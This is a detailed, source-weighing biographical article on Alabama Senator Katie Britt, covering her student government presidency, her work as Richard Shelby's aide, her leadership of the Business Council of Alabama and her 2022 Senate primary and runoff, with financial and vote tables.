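# Katie Britt's career: Senate staffer, business lobbyist and US Senator

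## University of Alabama, Richard Shelby's office and law practice, 2000 to 2018

Katie Boyd Britt is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has represented Alabama in the United States Senate since January 2023. She comes from Enterprise, in the Wiregrass region of southeastern Alabama. She is the first woman Alabama voters have elected to the Senate, as the two women who held the state's seats before her were both appointed, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Katie Britt*. She had never run for statewide office before her Senate race, but she had worked twice on the staff of Richard Shelby, whose seat she won.

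Shelby served in the Senate from 1987 to 2023, longer than any other Alabamian has. Before that he spent eight years in the state senate and four terms in the US House of Representatives. He was a Democrat until 1994, when he joined the Republicans. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Richard Shelby* attributes his importance largely to his standing on the Senate Banking and Appropriations committees and to the federal money he steered to Alabama through them.

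Appropriations are the yearly laws that set how much each federal agency may spend. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber draft them, and a senator on the full committee can push for specific items in the bills. The majority party usually makes its longest-serving member on a committee the chair, so a state that keeps re-electing the same senator can end up with far more influence over spending than its population would suggest. The subcommittee on commerce, justice and science alone allocated about $64 billion, Todd Stacy reported in *Shelby taps Dayne Cutrell for Chief of Staff*, including money for Gulf fisheries, a large new FBI complex in Huntsville and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in the same city.

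Britt worked for Shelby as deputy press secretary, press secretary and chief of staff. A press secretary, helped by a deputy, answers reporters, writes the senator's public statements and arranges interviews. A chief of staff is the senior aide who runs the senator's office. At a Judiciary Committee hearing in February 2025, Britt, by then a senator, spoke of knowing "what it takes to make it all work" and to put the boss and the state in the best position (Senator Katie Britt's office, 2025). Staff members don't cast votes, so their work leaves few public traces, and most descriptions of what Britt did for Shelby come from Shelby, from Britt or from people who had just hired her.

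### Student government and the Machine

Britt, then Katie Boyd, graduated from Enterprise High School in 2000 and earned a degree in political science from the University of Alabama in 2004.

Sources disagree on whether that degree was a Bachelor of Arts or a Bachelor of Science. *About Senator Britt*, the biography from Katie Britt's Senate office, lists a B.A. Alabama Political Reporter's *Shelby's Chief of Staff Katie Britt chosen to lead Business Council* (2018) also lists a B.A. and adds a minor in Blount Liberal Arts. Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' records, lists a B.S., as does Iowa State University's Archives of Women's Political Communication, whose profile draws on Ballotpedia and Britt's campaign website. The Senate biography is the better guide, though its information presumably came from Britt.

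According to *Katie Boyd*, a University of Alabama profile from her last spring there, she was president of her sorority, Chi Omega, and a student member of the Board of Trustees. Her main office was president of the Student Government Association (SGA), the university's elected student government. The post has some prestige in Alabama. The SGA's *Previous SGA Presidents* begins with Lister Hill and includes John Sparkman, both later US senators, and Don Siegelman, later governor.

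Britt has traced her decision to run back to her earlier campaign for vice president for student affairs. She recalled on a podcast in 2025 that, after a debate, a friend praised her performance and told her it was too bad she would go no further "because you're a girl". Her Senate office published this recollection, made more than twenty years after the event, in *ICYMI* (2025). Women had won the presidency before, including Emily McMurphy, who held it in 2000–01, Britt's first year at the university.

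Britt won the presidency of the University of Alabama's Student Government Association for 2003–04 in a repeat election. University officials ordered it after finding irregularities in the first vote, held online on March 10–12, 2003. In the second, on April 1–2, 2,649 students cast paper ballots in the Ferguson Center, the student union. The university's *Boyd Elected SGA President at UA* announced the winners but did not give their vote totals or explain the irregularities.

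Anyone who won an SGA election in those years had to deal with the Machine. *How does the Machine survive at UA?*, in the student newspaper The Crimson White, described it as a century-old underground organization of fraternity and sorority members that controls campus elections. The FBI investigated the group in 1983, when John Bolus, a student from outside it, was SGA president. In 1993, an attacker beat and stabbed Minda Riley, an independent candidate for president, in her home. Riley blamed the Machine, according to The Crimson White's *the historic sga shutdown 30 years ago*. Administrators then abolished the SGA, which did not return until 1996, but they never officially held any organization responsible, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *u of alabama tries to deter bloc voting in campus elections*.

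Britt's relationship to this bloc is hard to establish. Yellowhammer News reported in *The University of Alabama 'Machine' strikes back, dominates campus elections* that no independent won the presidency between John Merrill in 1986 and Elliot Spillers in 2015. If that is right, Britt did not win as an independent, and a sorority president backed by the Machine would fit the pattern. But this inference from an article about other people's elections falls well short of proving that she belonged to the group.

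However, when Britt spoke on campus in 2024, The Crimson White reported in *Randall Scholars host Sen. Katie Britt* that as president she "went against the Machine" by vetoing a proposal that would have made independent campaigns more difficult. It added that independents made up most of her cabinet. The report came two decades after the events and gave neither the date nor the wording of the proposal. The two accounts are compatible, since a president can owe her election to a bloc and later oppose it.

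### The morning-after pill resolution

In October 2003 the SGA Senate, the student legislature, unanimously passed a resolution urging the university's Russell Student Health Center to offer the morning-after pill. Doctors there already prescribed the drug, but the center's pharmacy did not supply it. Britt did not veto the resolution, and that caused her trouble much later. A rival's 2022 campaign advertisement used the phrase "abortion pills", which was inaccurate because the morning-after pill is emergency contraception and cannot end an established pregnancy.

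Britt did not veto the resolution, and whether she had the power to do so is disputed. Two weeks after the vote, she vetoed another SGA Senate resolution, which called for a limit of one parking ticket in any 24 hours, according to a report by the conservative outlet 1819 News that Alabama Today summarized in *Katie Britt's SGA presidential past brought into question*. Opponents promptly questioned her authority to veto it. In February 2004, The Crimson White looked into whether she had that authority but found no answer.

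Alabama Political Reporter's *Fact check* included comments, left out by 1819 News, that Britt made to the student newspaper on February 12, 2004. She said that a president should be able to veto legislation but that it was unclear whether she could. "I would have questioned more resolutions if this discrepancy was cleared up," she said. In 2022 her campaign told the outlet that she had not supported the pill resolution and, as president, had no vote on it. Britt said it was one of the things on campus that she "had no control of".

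That last claim goes further than the evidence. A president who vetoes a parking resolution is acting as if she has the power to do so, and the doubts reported in February arose from that veto. Britt could have tried a veto two weeks earlier, though it is unclear whether it would have worked, since the senators had voted unanimously and nobody had settled what the rules allowed.

The SGA constitution eventually settled whether the president could veto resolutions. *Constitutional Amendment C-07-19*, by Murray and Townsend, reproduces a later version that sorts student legislation by its effect. The president may veto acts that start a program needing SGA money and bills that change the budget or the code of laws, but two-thirds of the senators voting can override the veto. Resolutions are only "expressions of sentiment", and the president may not veto them. This version doesn't establish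 what the rules were in 2003, but it suggests why the veto against the Machine reported by The Crimson White may not support either side, since a change to election rules would probably have been a bill, not a resolution.

None of this shows what Britt thought of the pill at the time. Her February 2004 remark was about the veto power in general, and when she said in 2022 that she was "100% pro-life", she was describing her views as a candidate.

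### Press aide, university aide and lawyer

Britt interned in Shelby's office during college, Allison Law reported in *'Don't count anyone out'*. In 2023 Britt told the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, that she had first walked into the Hart Senate Office Building as an intern 20 years before. She joined Shelby's staff as deputy press secretary in May 2004, later became press secretary, and stayed until 2007.

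Yellowhammer News' *Katie Boyd Britt is a 2019 Woman of Impact* says Britt was 23 when she ran Shelby's press department, which would mean she was promoted in 2005 or early 2006, and calls her the youngest press secretary in the Senate. The Business Council of Alabama (2018) made the same claim when it hired her. The age is plausible, but neither source compared her with press secretaries in other offices, so the ranking is best treated as unverified.

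In 2007 she returned to Tuscaloosa as special assistant to Robert Witt, the university's president. Earlier, while she led the SGA, organizers of a pro-tax rally at the university had listed both her and Witt as platform guests, according to a news report that FreedomWorks reposted as *Pro-, anti-tax rallies to be held Wednesday*. Her published biographies don't give her duties under Witt or the date she left the job.

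In 2004, Britt expected to work for Shelby and start law school the following fall, but Vote Smart dates her studies at the University of Alabama School of Law to 2010–2013. She served on the school's moot court board, competed on its tax moot court team, and received her law degree in 2013.

Britt's first law firm, Johnston Barton Proctor & Rose in Birmingham, failed in 2014. She and several colleagues moved to the Birmingham office of Butler Snow, a Mississippi-based firm, according to *Katie Britt* on Bhamwiki, a local reference site. She later transferred to Montgomery, the state capital, to work on state governmental affairs, which involves dealing with lawmakers and agencies for clients.

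Accounts of this work differ in emphasis. Alabama Today's *Personnel note* described a corporate practice centered on mergers and acquisitions and credited Britt with starting and leading Butler Snow's government affairs practice in Alabama. Stacy, in *Katie Britt named to lead Business Council of Alabama*, wrote of "government and corporate relations" and mentioned that she had sat on the Business Council's board. Neither named a client or a transaction. Britt had less than two years to build the practice between Johnston Barton's collapse and her next leave of absence.

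### Shelby's campaign and chief of staff

That leave began in November 2015, when Britt became deputy campaign manager and communications director for Shelby's re-election campaign. He won a sixth term in November 2016.

Katie Britt was already Shelby's chief of staff by the November 2016 election. Bill Britt (2016), the editor-in-chief of Alabama Political Reporter and no relation to her, reported the appointment in *Britt Puts Another Crack in the Glass Ceiling as Chief of Staff* on September 13, eight weeks before the vote. He wrote that she had left Butler Snow to rejoin the senator's team that month. The Encyclopedia of Alabama and the Iowa State archive both place the appointment after the election, but they are summaries written years later, so his report is stronger evidence. Her Senate biography gives only the year 2016, which is consistent with his report.

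The Yellowhammer News profile, published after she had left, gave the fullest description of her duties. It called her Shelby's top adviser on law, policy, communications and campaigns, and said she was responsible for fundraising and for his leadership PAC, a committee through which a politician raises money for other candidates. It also said she directed long-term legislative strategy, especially on appropriations for Alabama. In 2018, Shelby praised her for building relationships with lawmakers of both parties and negotiating complex legislation. These duties are plausible for a chief of staff, but neither the profile nor Shelby's praise identified a bill, a project or a sum of money that depended on her.

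The Iowa State archive lists Britt as head of Shelby's Judicial Nomination Task Force. Senators customarily advise the White House on candidates for federal courts in their home states, so a group with that name presumably helped Shelby choose whom to recommend. The archive does not list the group's members, meetings or nominees.

The Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court in 2017 and Brett Kavanaugh in 2018, both while Britt was chief of staff. Her 2022 campaign told Alabama Political Reporter that she had supported the two confirmations. Such support is unsurprising for a Republican senator's senior aide and is not evidence that she helped secure either confirmation.

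Shelby's influence grew sharply in April 2018, when he became chairman of the Appropriations Committee. Alabama Political Reporter's *Opinion Inside the Statehouse* (2018) argued that the post had probably made him the greatest of Alabama's senators, ahead of Hill and Sparkman. Britt ran his personal office for about eight months while he was chairman. A separate committee staff drafted the spending bills.

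Her departure became official on December 7, 2018, when the Business Council of Alabama, the state's main business lobby, voted to hire her as president. Shelby, who later backed her for his Senate seat, called her "invaluable". He chose Dayne Cutrell, who had been staff director of the subcommittee on commerce, justice and science, to replace her.

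## Head of the Business Council of Alabama, 2019 to 2021

Britt became president and chief executive of the Business Council of Alabama (BCA) on January 2, 2019. She was the first woman to lead it, according to Alabama Today's *Katie Britt leaves Richard Shelby’s office to lead Business Council of Alabama*. The BCA is a statewide association of employers that lobbies the state government and backs candidates. A revolt by some of its largest members ended her predecessor's tenure six months before she arrived.

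The BCA dates from 1985, when the Alabama Chamber of Commerce merged with the Associated Industries of Alabama. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Business Council of Alabama* puts its membership at more than 4,000 businesses. Press releases from Britt's time said the BCA represented "nearly 1 million working Alabamians". That figure appears to count everyone who works for a member company or a business in an allied local chamber of commerce, and most of those people presumably had no say in the BCA's lobbying.

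Nine committees of business representatives draft the BCA's positions on subjects such as taxes, health and labor, and its board approves them at an annual meeting. Its staff then take these positions to legislators and state agencies. The BCA has, for example, opposed any state minimum wage above the federal one and called for the repeal of the Affordable Care Act.

The BCA also has a political action committee, ProgressPAC, which it created in 1993 to give money to candidates. Members contribute voluntarily, and regional committees and the two boards discuss whom to endorse. The BCA openly connects this campaign money to its lobbying, writing in *BCA’s ProgressPAC Endorsements 2026* (2026) that "Legislative success happens when the right people are elected." A legislator talking to a BCA lobbyist knows that the BCA will also be choosing candidates to support at the next election. The sums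 are large for state politics. Well after Britt had left, ProgressPAC had raised about $4.2 million for the 2026 elections, according to Yellowhammer News' *Business Council of Alabama’s PAC reports over $4.2 million in fundraising*.

Members also fund the BCA's ordinary operations. The Associated Press (2018) reported from the group's tax filings that most of its money comes from dues and assessments. Losing a few big companies can therefore seriously damage it.

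### The 2018 split

Alabama Power, the state's largest electric utility, left the BCA in June 2018. Billy Canary had run the council since 2003, and the company had wanted him out for almost a year. Its spokesman cited "leadership and effectiveness". According to Stacy, in *Alabama Power severs ties with BCA*, they also differed over policy: Canary was an outspoken supporter of education reform and right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that make workers pay a union, and Alabama Power cared less about both.

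BCA chairman Perry Hand said that Alabama Power's chief executive, Mark Crosswhite, had demanded Canary's removal by May 1 and then by June 1. The BCA's leaders offered to have a new chief executive in place by January 1, 2019, after the elections, but Crosswhite refused to wait. In his withdrawal letter of June 18, reported in Alabama Today's *Alabama Power withdraws from Business Council of Alabama*, he accused the BCA of having "needlessly alienated federal and state officials" and let its finances decline. Hand replied in a letter from the Business Council of Alabama (2018) that the company hadn't been a member since April because it had stopped paying its dues.

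Regions Bank and PowerSouth Energy Cooperative confirmed their departures the next day, and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, the state's largest health insurer, left the day after. PowerSouth's chief executive, Gary Smith, was blunter than Crosswhite. "Our problem with BCA is simply Billy Canary and his leadership," he wrote in a letter published in Alabama Political Reporter's *PowerSouth CEO explains why companies are leaving BCA*.

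The BCA announced Canary's departure on July 6. He took a fellowship at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and Mark Colson, a senior BCA employee, ran the organization in the interim. On August 15 the board adopted a new structure, and Alabama Power, Regions, PowerSouth and Blue Cross came back. Stacy reports in *Business Council changes governance; major companies return* that the new executive committee had five seats for large corporations, five for smaller ones and one for a workers' compensation fund. The chief executives of all four returning companies sat on the committee.

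The members had returned more than four months before Britt started, so she can't take credit for bringing them back. By December Crosswhite was chairing the executive committee, and he welcomed her appointment on its behalf, praising her "special ability to work with and unite people". After that summer's departures, uniting people was probably a large part of the job.

The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Business Council Of Alabama* show what the split cost and how the BCA did afterwards.

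| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Surplus or deficit ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.32 | 4.35 | −0.03 | 6.04 |
| 2018 | 3.84 | 4.40 | −0.57 | 4.77 |
| 2019 | 5.07 | 5.21 | −0.13 | 5.23 |
| 2020 | 4.03 | 3.39 | +0.64 | 6.29 |
| 2021 | 4.69 | 4.07 | +0.61 | 7.25 |

Revenue rose by about a third in Britt's first year, as expected once the big companies were paying dues again. The BCA still ran a deficit, but it would have had a surplus without the $548,000 it paid Canary, who had left the year before with time remaining on his contract. In 2020 revenue fell by about a million dollars, and the BCA cut its spending by more than that. Britt deserves some credit for the cuts, since she had more control over spending than over the members' return. Her own pay was $369,028 in 2019 and $430,574 in 2020, well below the $593,033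 that Canary received in 2018.

### Was she a lobbyist?

Katie Britt was a registered lobbyist during at least two of her years at the BCA, and opponents used the word "lobbyist" against her in 2022. The Alabama Ethics Commission's *Registered Lobbyist List* (2019) and *Registered Lobbyist List* (2020) both include her, with the BCA as her principal, meaning the party on whose behalf she lobbied.

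The chief executive of an Alabama trade association who left all contact with legislators to her staff would not have had to register as a lobbyist. Alabama law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, the governor's decision to sign or veto it, or regulations, and it exempts public testimony. Under the Code of Alabama (2023), lobbyists include anyone who does this "as a regular and usual part of employment", even for no extra pay. The Code's *Registration of Lobbyists Required; Filing of Supplemental Registration* (2020) requires lobbyists to register by January 31 each year or within ten days of starting, pay $100, and list the subjects of their lobbying. It also requires the employer to sign a statement authorizing the lobbying and promising not to make pay depend on whether a bill passes.

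Britt was also one of several lobbyists for the BCA. The 2019 list includes at least two of her employees, David Cole and Molly Cagle, and an outside lobbyist, Josh Blades, whose other clients included Facebook and Pfizer. It is therefore hard to separate her part in any particular bill from theirs.

It is less clear whether she was a registered lobbyist in 2021. She does not appear on the Alabama Ethics Commission's *2021 Registered Lobbyist List* (2022), but the commission updates its lists continuously, and that version dates from January 7, 2022, months after she had resigned. She may have registered for the legislative session early in 2021 and dropped off the list later. It is also unclear whether she registered while at Butler Snow. The firm was on the 2019 list, with clients including AT&T Alabama and Autism Speaks, but Britt had left by then. She started the firm's government affairs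 practice in Alabama but may not have registered, since lawyers in such a practice can advise clients without lobbying for them.

### The fuel tax

The first big bill of Britt's tenure was Governor Kay Ivey's Rebuild Alabama plan, which raised the state's fuel tax by 10 cents a gallon to pay for roads and bridges. Unusually for a business lobby, the BCA endorsed the tax increase on February 27, 2019, eight weeks after Britt started. She argued that neighboring states had already paid for better roads and that Alabama was losing employers to them. In Business Council of Alabama's *BCA Issues Statement on Rebuild Alabama Act being Signed into law* (2019), she said the state could hardly persuade outsiders to invest in Alabama if it would not invest in itself first.

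On March 8, the morning of the House vote, Britt described her lobbying in Business Alabama's *Is the road to the future being paved in the Alabama House*. She said the BCA was talking to legislators about their objections and districts, asking its members what problems the roads caused them, and "putting that information in front of the right legislators". The same day, five large local chambers of commerce and their state association joined the BCA in supporting the plan, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Five major chambers of commerce join in support of Ivey’s infrastructure plan* (2019).

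Britt said two objections remained. The first was that some people thought they would pay thousands of dollars a year. The BCA answered that the average driver would pay $4.58 a month, a figure it had worked out with the Alabama Transportation Institute. At 10 cents a gallon, that driver buys about 46 gallons a month. The estimate is reasonable for such a driver, but someone with a long rural commute would pay more, and it leaves out later increases. The second objection was that the state might spend the money on something else. Britt said the BCA had worked to get a strong accountability provision into the bill, and she credited Senator Clyde Chambliss with leading that effort.

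The House passed the bill 84–20 and the Senate 28–6. Ivey signed it on March 12, according to the Alabama Department of Revenue's *Notice* (2019). The gasoline tax rose by 6 cents that September, to 24 cents a gallon, and by 2 cents in each of the next two Octobers. From October 2023 it would follow an index of highway construction costs, changing by at most a cent at each adjustment. The law also set annual fees of $200 for electric vehicles and $100 for plug-in hybrids, and allowed up to $11.7 million of the revenue to support borrowing for the Port of Mobile.

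The BCA got the Rebuild Alabama Act it wanted, but Britt may have had little to do with it. The governor and the leaders of both parties in both chambers backed the bill, and neither vote was close. The BCA's *Governor Signs Rebuild Alabama Act into Law* described it as the result of "four years of hard work", and Britt had been at the council for only the last ten weeks of that time.

### Tax credits and the census

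According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's entry on Britt, she worked with the state government to renew two economic incentives, the Alabama Jobs Act and the Growing Alabama credit. The Jobs Act gives tax incentives to companies that create jobs in the state. Growing Alabama gives a state tax credit to companies and individuals who donate cash to local economic development organizations, which use the money to prepare industrial sites, research parks or inland ports (Tax Notes, 2021).

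Both programs expired in 2020. Ivey kept them going with an emergency proclamation on December 11, and in February 2021 the legislature renewed them retroactively, until July 31, 2023. The Jobs Act's cap rose from $300 million to $325 million and then to $350 million in 2022, while Growing Alabama's cap doubled from $10 million to $20 million a year, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Senate reauthorizes Jobs Act and Growing Alabama Act* (2021). Legislators also added credits for medical research, for rural, minority-owned and female-owned businesses, and for automakers that ship cars through Mobile.

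The Senate passed the renewal without dissent (Alabama Retail Association, *Enhanced economic incentives extended until July 31, 2023*, 2021). The BCA may have helped shape the larger caps, but the bill needed little help to pass because no senator opposed it and the governor had already acted to protect it.

Britt also worked to increase participation in the 2020 census, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama. Employers had a stake in the count because it determines how many seats each state has in the US House of Representatives and affects how much federal money it receives. Alabama had been at risk of losing one of its seven seats but kept them all. Many public bodies and private groups were also urging people to respond, so nobody can say how many people did so because of the BCA.

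### The pandemic

In November 2020 the BCA ran a campaign called "Keep Alabama Open", which Britt led, according to the encyclopedia. The campaign opposed a repeat of that spring's business closures. Alabama's businesses were open by November, under a statewide mask order that Ivey had issued in July.

The BCA wanted to protect businesses from lawsuits by customers or workers who thought they had caught COVID-19 on their premises. Ivey had already granted this immunity by emergency proclamation on May 8, 2020, but it depended on the state of emergency. Senate Bill 30, sponsored by Senator Arthur Orr, put the immunity into permanent law, according to the Alabama Retail Association's *Civil immunity protection against COVID-19 lawsuits is law in Alabama*.

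The law covers businesses, health care providers, churches, schools and government bodies that try to follow official health guidance. It does not protect them from claims of "wanton, reckless, willful or intentional misconduct", as Husch Blackwell's *50 state update on covid 19 business liability protections* explained. A customer who fell ill through the ordinary carelessness of a shop that was trying to follow the rules would generally have no claim.

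Law360's *Ala. Gov. Signs Law Shielding Businesses From Virus Liability* (2021) reported that the Senate passed the bill 28–1 on February 4, 2021, and that Ivey signed it on February 12. Its opponents were Democrats, including Senator Vivian Davis Figures of Mobile and Representative Chris England. Surprisingly, Beasley Allen, a Montgomery law firm that specializes in suing companies, supported the bill, calling it a balance between consumers and businesses. The firm's founder, Jere Beasley, stressed that people could still sue over a company's "greed or recklessness". If even these plaintiffs' lawyers accepted the bill, the BCA probably faced little organized resistance.

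Britt's public statements show little about her own part in either of the February 2021 bills. She said the BCA was "thrilled" about both the liability law (Alabama Political Reporter, 2021) and the tax credits (Business Council of Alabama, *Key Economic Development Incentives Reauthorized by Legislature*).

She resigned in June 2021 to run for Shelby's seat. The BCA paid her $243,953 for the part of the year she worked. It brought in Robin Stone as interim president, and Helena Duncan, one of Britt's senior vice presidents, later took the job permanently.

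## The 2022 Senate election

Britt announced her candidacy on June 8, 2021, four months after Shelby said he would not seek a seventh term. Republicans running for the Senate in Alabama usually find the primary harder than the general election. Donald Trump won 62 percent of the state's vote in 2020, and three independent forecasters rated the seat solid or safe for his party, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate election in Alabama, 2022 (May 24 Republican primary)*. The only Democrat to win a recent Senate race in the state was Doug Jones, who won a special election in 2017 and lost by about 20 points in 2020.

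A candidate needs more than half the vote to win the primary outright. If nobody gets that, the top two meet in a runoff, which in 2022 came four weeks later. A candidate can therefore advance by finishing second, but one with a devoted minority and little other support will probably lose the runoff.

### The candidates

Mo Brooks, a six-term congressman from the Huntsville area, was a founding member of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. He had voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory and had spoken at Trump's rally on January 6, 2021, just before the attack on the Capitol. His advertisements featured that speech. He also promised to oppose Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, and held town halls he called the "Fire McConnell Tour".

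Michael Durant entered the race in October 2021. He was the Army pilot whose helicopter Somali fighters shot down in 1993, an episode told in the book and film *Black Hawk Down*. He later founded an engineering company. He had never held office, and he paid for most of his campaign himself. Two other candidates, Lynda Blanchard and Jessica Taylor, dropped out that winter.

Britt's platform was conventional for a Republican in 2022. She called for smaller government, a wall on the Mexican border, and more staff and technology for the Border Patrol. She promised to protect Alabama's military bases, having grown up near one of them, Fort Rucker. Her first television advertisements stressed her opposition to abortion.

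She also gave credence to Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Dozens of court rulings and recounts contradicted the claim that the election was stolen, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, and audits found no widespread fraud that would have changed the result, according to The Week's *Trump walks back endorsement of 'woke' Mo Brooks in Alabama Senate primary*. Britt held no office in January 2021, so unlike Brooks, she did not have to vote on certification.

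Kim Chandler and Jill Colvin of the Associated Press wrote in *2022 Alabama Primary Election Results* (2022) that Brooks and Britt held similar views. So the candidates fought mostly about who was a real conservative and who was funding each campaign.

### June 2021 to May 2022

Brooks began far ahead of Britt, whom most Republican voters had no reason to know. Trump had endorsed him on April 7, 2021, and in a poll later that month he had 59 percent to Britt's 9. Some accounts put her support at about 2 percent when she entered the race.

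Her first success was in fundraising. She raised $2.24 million in 23 days, a quarterly record for an Alabama Republican in a federal race, and more than 90 percent of the donations came from Alabamians, according to The Hill's *Alabama's Katie Britt breaks fundraising record in Senate bid*. Brooks raised $824,000 in the whole quarter.

Trump attacked her on July 10, a few days after she announced that total. He said she was "not in any way qualified" and called her the "assistant" of a "RINO Senator" (a Republican in name only, meaning Shelby), though she had run Shelby's office. Britt replied that she would trust the judgment of Alabamians and fight her own battles, according to Alabama Political Reporter. A Roll Call column, *Sexist comments followed by silence mar Alabama Senate race* (2021), complained that nobody seemed willing to condemn the "assistant" remark publicly.

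By early November 2021, Britt and Brooks were roughly level in the polls. Durant then overtook them both. In mid-March 2022, a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal put Durant at 35 percent, Britt at 28 and Brooks at 16.

Trump withdrew his endorsement of Brooks on March 23. He cited a rally in Cullman the previous August, where Brooks was booed for telling the crowd to put the 2020 election behind them, and said Brooks had gone "woke". But Trump had waited seven months to object, by which time Brooks had fallen from 41 percent to 16 in Cygnal's polls. Chandler and Colvin reported that many people saw the withdrawal as an attempt to save face. Brooks attributed it to his having told Trump that there was no way to "rescind" the 2020 election or remove Biden. All of these could have played a part, but the timing best fits Brooks's fall in the polls.

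Brooks gained support after losing Trump's endorsement, rising from 12 percent in an Emerson College poll in late March to 29 percent in the primary, while Durant fell from 33 percent to 23. Steven Law, who ran a super PAC close to McConnell, attributed Durant's fall to Britt's attacks on him and thought Brooks had probably gained from it, according to The Hill's *Top Senate GOP PAC spent millions against Mo Brooks*.

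### The money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Bloomberg Government's *Alabama Senate GOP Primary Draws Unprecedented Outside Spending* reported that by early May the race was already the most expensive Republican Senate primary in Alabama's history. The table combines the campaigns' receipts, which Ballotpedia took from Federal Election Commission (FEC) data, with super PAC spending up to the primary, from an OpenSecrets analysis published in 1819 News' *Superpac spending more than $24.5M on Alabama U.S. Senate race*.

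| Candidate | Campaign receipts ($ million) | Super PAC spending in favor ($ million) | Super PAC spending against ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britt | 11.45 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Brooks | 3.62 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Durant | 10.03 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Britt's receipts cover the period through the end of 2022, so they include money for the general election. She had raised about $7.5 million by the runoff campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *McConnell Allies Boost Katie Britt in Alabama Senate Runoff*. Durant, who drew on his own fortune, probably had the largest campaign fund in the primary.

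Bloomberg Government reported in the same article that outside groups had spent nearly $20 million to help Britt, which looks too high. Outside groups spent about $13.6 million supporting her or opposing her two rivals up to the primary, and Bloomberg Government counted only $2.9 million in super PAC advertisements for all sides after that.

Shelby was one of her largest backers. In November 2021 The Washington Post reported that he planned to give $5 million to a super PAC supporting her, and by March 2022 Politico reported a figure of up to $6 million. Defend America, the leadership PAC that Britt had overseen as his chief of staff, eventually gave about $5.5 million to a super PAC called Alabama Christian Conservatives, according to FEC records that the columnist J. Pepper Bryars traced in *Here's who funded some of those silly Pro-Katie Britt advertisements*. The last $3 million came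 on May 26, two days after the primary.

The Hill reported instead that Shelby put about $2 million into another group, Alabama's Future, but it was describing reports the group had not yet filed. Bryars, who openly disliked the pro-Britt advertising, used the filed records and listed four donors to Alabama's Future, none of them Shelby. The largest was Great Southern Wood Preserving, an Alabama lumber company, which gave $3 million. Bryars' figures also match Bloomberg Government's total of just over $7.5 million from groups linked to Shelby and McConnell: $5.5 million from Defend America and $2 million from McConnell's allies at the Senate Leadership Fund.

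Alabama's Future sent $3 million to Alabama Christian Conservatives, which sent $4.7 million to Alabama RINO PAC, registered at the same house in Austin, Texas. Alabama RINO PAC then spent $2.6 million attacking Durant.

Brooks relied on the Club for Growth, a national group that favors low taxes and low government spending. Its super PAC spent $4.4 million supporting him and opposing Britt. The super PAC reported no further spending in the weeks after the primary, although a linked group bought $400,000 of television time in early June.

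Alabama Patriots, the super PAC supporting Durant, may have hurt him. It raised about $4.85 million, according to ProPublica's *Alabama Patriots Pac*. OpenSecrets found that $4.2 million of this came from America's Promise, a liberal group that had raised more than half its money from seven wealthy people on the West Coast. Durant's rivals used this to question whether he was a conservative.

### "Bought and paid for by the Swamp"

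Britt's opponents could easily attack her as a lobbyist whom a retiring senator wanted to install in his seat. Brooks called her a RINO who was weak on illegal immigration and favored higher taxes, presumably referring to the fuel tax she had backed at the Business Council. Durant went back to the student resolution on the morning-after pill. Brooks' spokesman, Will Hampson, called her McConnell's candidate, said she was "bought and paid for by the Swamp" and predicted that Trump would never support her.

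Calling Britt a lobbyist was accurate, since she had registered as one, but calling her "McConnell's candidate" was less accurate. Law told The Hill that national Republicans would have been equally satisfied with Durant. The spending supports this, since Alabama's Future spent $3.6 million attacking Brooks and only $357,000 promoting Britt. Britt benefited because McConnell's allies wanted to keep Brooks out of the Senate.

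Britt responded by presenting the fact that she had never held office as a strength. She cast Brooks as a career politician and herself as part of a new generation of conservatives. "People want new blood," she told reporters on the day of the runoff. She had also pointed to her Alabama donors early on, saying the state needed "a Senator FOR Alabama". The contrast with Brooks was real, since he had first won office about 40 years earlier. But Britt was hardly an outsider, as she had been Shelby's chief of staff and was backed by $5.5 million from his PAC. The charge that she was his protégée was basically correct, though primary voters don't seem to have minded much.

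### The votes and Trump's endorsement

Britt led the primary on May 24 by more than 15 points but fell short of a majority. Brooks asked Trump to back him again, but Trump endorsed Britt on June 10, eleven days before the runoff, calling her a "fearless America First warrior". She had been seeking his support since March, according to The Independent's *Trump endorses Katie Britt in Alabama Senate race*.

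Katie Britt won the June 21 runoff with 63 percent of the vote. The runoff totals below come from Ballotpedia's *United States Senate election in Alabama, 2022 (June 21 Republican primary runoff)*.

| Candidate | Primary, May 24 | Runoff, June 21 | Change in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britt | 289,425 (44.8%) | 253,251 (63.0%) | −36,174 |
| Brooks | 188,539 (29.2%) | 148,636 (37.0%) | −39,903 |
| Durant | 150,817 (23.3%) | – | – |
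| Three others | 17,959 (2.8%) | – | – |
| Total | 646,740 | 401,887 | −244,853 |

The 18-point rise in Britt's share of the vote just after Trump endorsed her is mostly not evidence of his influence. Both finalists received fewer votes than in May, and Britt's lead grew only from 100,886 votes to 104,615. Her percentage rose because about 169,000 people had voted for candidates who were no longer on the ballot, and turnout fell by even more than that. Durant said he would vote for neither finalist, according to Ballotpedia's *Britt wins Republican primary runoff for U.S. Senate in Alabama* (2022), and many of his supporters may have stayed home.

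A fairer baseline is Britt's share of the primary votes cast for either her or Brooks, which was 60.6 percent. She won 63.0 percent in the runoff, so the combined effect of Trump's endorsement, Durant's supporters and everything else that changed in those four weeks was about two and a half points.

The polls suggest much the same. In two surveys from June 6–9, just before the endorsement, Britt led Brooks 55–36 and 51–39. McLaughlin & Associates, the Republican firm that ran the first survey, polled again on June 13–16 and found her ahead 58–33, a change well within the margin of error. Cygnal's mid-March poll is even stronger evidence, because Britt led Brooks 51–28 in a hypothetical runoff while Trump still officially backed him.

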